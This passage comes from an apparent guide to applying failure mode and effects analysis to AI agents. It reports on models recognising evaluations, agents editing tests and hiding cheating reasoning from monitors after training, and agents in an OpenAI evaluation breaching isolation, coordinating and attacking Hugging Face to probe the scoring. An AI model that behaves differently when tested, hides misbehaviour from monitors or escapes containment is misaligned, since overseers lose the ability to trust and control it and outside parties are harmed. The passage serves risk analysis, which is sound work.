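When rating detection for hardware, the analyst can usually assume that checking a part doesn't change how the part behaves. Volkswagen's diesel cars were an exception. In 2015, American regulators found that the cars' software recognised an emissions test and ran the exhaust controls fully only during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

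Language models can also often tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of transcripts from evaluations and from ordinary use, and asked which were which. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a small group of people scored 0.92. A model that recognises a test may still behave the same way in it, and the experiment did not measure whether behaviour changed. But test results are usually assumed to carry over to real use because the model can't tell the difference, and these scores weaken that reason.

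If an agent did behave differently in evaluations, both ratings would be wrong. Suppose the coding agent edits tests in 3 per cent of customers' tasks but never when it recognises an evaluation, which it does four times out of five. In an evaluation with 1,000 tasks, it would edit tests in only about six. The company would measure a rate of 0.6 per cent and lower O, and might also lower D because its evaluation had caught some of the edits, even though the agent was no safer. Checking a random sample of real work avoids this. In 300 of the customers' tasks, the company would expect about nine edits, compared with two if the measured rate were correct.

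A control may also stop working once developers use it in training. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a second model to monitor an agent for cheating on coding tasks. The monitor caught about 95 per cent of the cheating when it had access to the agent's written reasoning, and about 60 per cent when it had access only to the agent's actions. They then trained the agent with a penalty whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. The agent kept cheating but stopped writing about it. An analyst who had given this monitor a good detection rating would have to measure it again after any such training, or keep it out of training.

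Automated checkers have trouble with other kinds of failure too. Bi and colleagues asked language models to read records of failed runs and identify the type of failure, and the best model was right 18.15 per cent of the time. Their method, which first turns the record into a graph of steps, raised accuracy to between 28 and 54 per cent. Sorting failures is harder than noticing them, so these figures don't translate directly into D, but with accuracy this low, it is risky to let a model fill in a worksheet from its logs.

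Occurrence and detection are hard to rate separately when a model can hide its failures. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to hide its cheating. METR's lowest estimate counts the cheating attempts METR found as failures, so any it missed would count as successes. Similarly, if a reviewer misses half of the tests the coding agent edited, the measured rate is half the true rate, and the analyst will rate the failure as rarer and easier to detect than it is.

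### Claiming completeness

An analyst can truthfully say that the team considered every entry on a published list of alignment failures. Claiming that no other failure is possible is much harder, because researchers compile these lists only from failures that somebody has already seen or imagined.

Sampling gives one indication of what such a list leaves out. Shah and colleagues chose 385 faults because that number estimates the share of any type to within five percentage points. It is too small to find rare types reliably. If one fault in 1,000 is of a certain type, the chance that a sample of 385 contains none is

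$$(1 - 0.001)^{385} \approx 0.68$$

The sample would therefore probably miss a type that accounts for about 14 of their 13,602 records.

Lists of failures can also differ widely in what they cover. Li and colleagues found that 63 per cent of their GitHub failures belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. When they checked 50 failures individually, the share was 78 per cent, but this check agreed with the comparison of types on only 36 of the 50. MAST focuses on systems with several agents, so it was unlikely to include everything, and it makes finer distinctions about how agents work together. Even so, an analyst who adopted one list as a complete set of failure modes would get a very different worksheet from a colleague who adopted the other.

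FMEA teams disagree nearly as much about ordinary processes with known steps. In *Is failure mode and effect analysis reliable?*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009) had two hospital teams analyse the use of the same two antibiotics. Each team listed 50 failures, and only 17 per cent were common to both. The teams also scored the failures differently and so set different priorities. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) compared a healthcare version of FMEA with a structured "what if" discussion at an anticoagulation clinic. The FMEA produced 72 risks and the discussion 61, and fewer than half of the risks on each list appeared on the other. Part of that difference may come from the methods rather than the people. Participants still found the workshops useful, which supports using such methods as prompts.

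*Validating FMEA output against incident learning data* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2015) compared an FMEA of radiotherapy planning with the department's own near-miss reports. The FMEA listed 63 failure modes, and the reports contained 33 kinds of near miss, 20 of which were also in the FMEA. The abstract, which appears on the science.gov page *Sample records for failure modes identified*, gives the share that the FMEA missed as 17 per cent, which is 13 of the 76 failures on either list. The FMEA missed 39 per cent of the 33 kinds of near miss, though the missed ones were less severe.

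Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from how many fish turn up in two separate catches, and an analyst can do the same with two lists. If the lists were independent, the total number of failures would be about

$$\frac{63 \times 33}{20} \approx 104$$

so about 28 would be on neither. Obvious failures are likely to turn up on both lists, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. The company could apply this to its coding agent by having two teams work separately. A small overlap would be a good reason not to claim completeness, though a large one could mean only that both teams had read the same taxonomy.

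Emergent misalignment shows that listing a failure may not be enough to get it investigated. In Betley and colleagues' survey, researchers rated a list of possible results that included the real ones, and they still found the real ones very surprising. An analyst who had included "fine-tuning on insecure code makes the model malicious in general" as a row would probably have given it the lowest occurrence rating and not looked into it further.

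### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

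The lists cover most of this incident, but no two would classify it the same way. The nearest intentional failures in Microsoft's 2019 taxonomy are attacks on machine-learning systems, but here such systems were the attackers and there was no human adversary. Reward hacking fits the interest in the scoring, and side effects fit the break-in. Specification gaming is plausible, but depends on what OpenAI rewarded in training. Syed and colleagues' headings would split the incident among unsafe tool use, cascading failure and perhaps an accountability gap.

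MAST's multi-agent entries fit the incident worst. They cover agents that withhold information, ignore each other or wander off the task, but the agents in this incident shared information and worked together far better than OpenAI wanted. In these entries, good communication is the intended function, so an analyst working through them would have been looking for the opposite failure.

OpenAI did state one function in advance, which was to keep the agents apart. That is enough for an ordinary FMEA row:

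| Item | Function | Failure mode | Local effect | System effect | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation between agents | Prevent each agent from exchanging data with the others | Agents can write to and read from a shared place | Agents exchange messages and files | Agents act together, including against outside companies | Alarm on any data that passes between runs; automatic stop |

To write the row, an analyst would only have had to ask what could happen if the isolation failed, without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face or knowing why the agents would try to understand the scoring. Severity would have been hard to rate because it depends on what 1,200 cooperating agents could do, and few analysts would have estimated that correctly in June.
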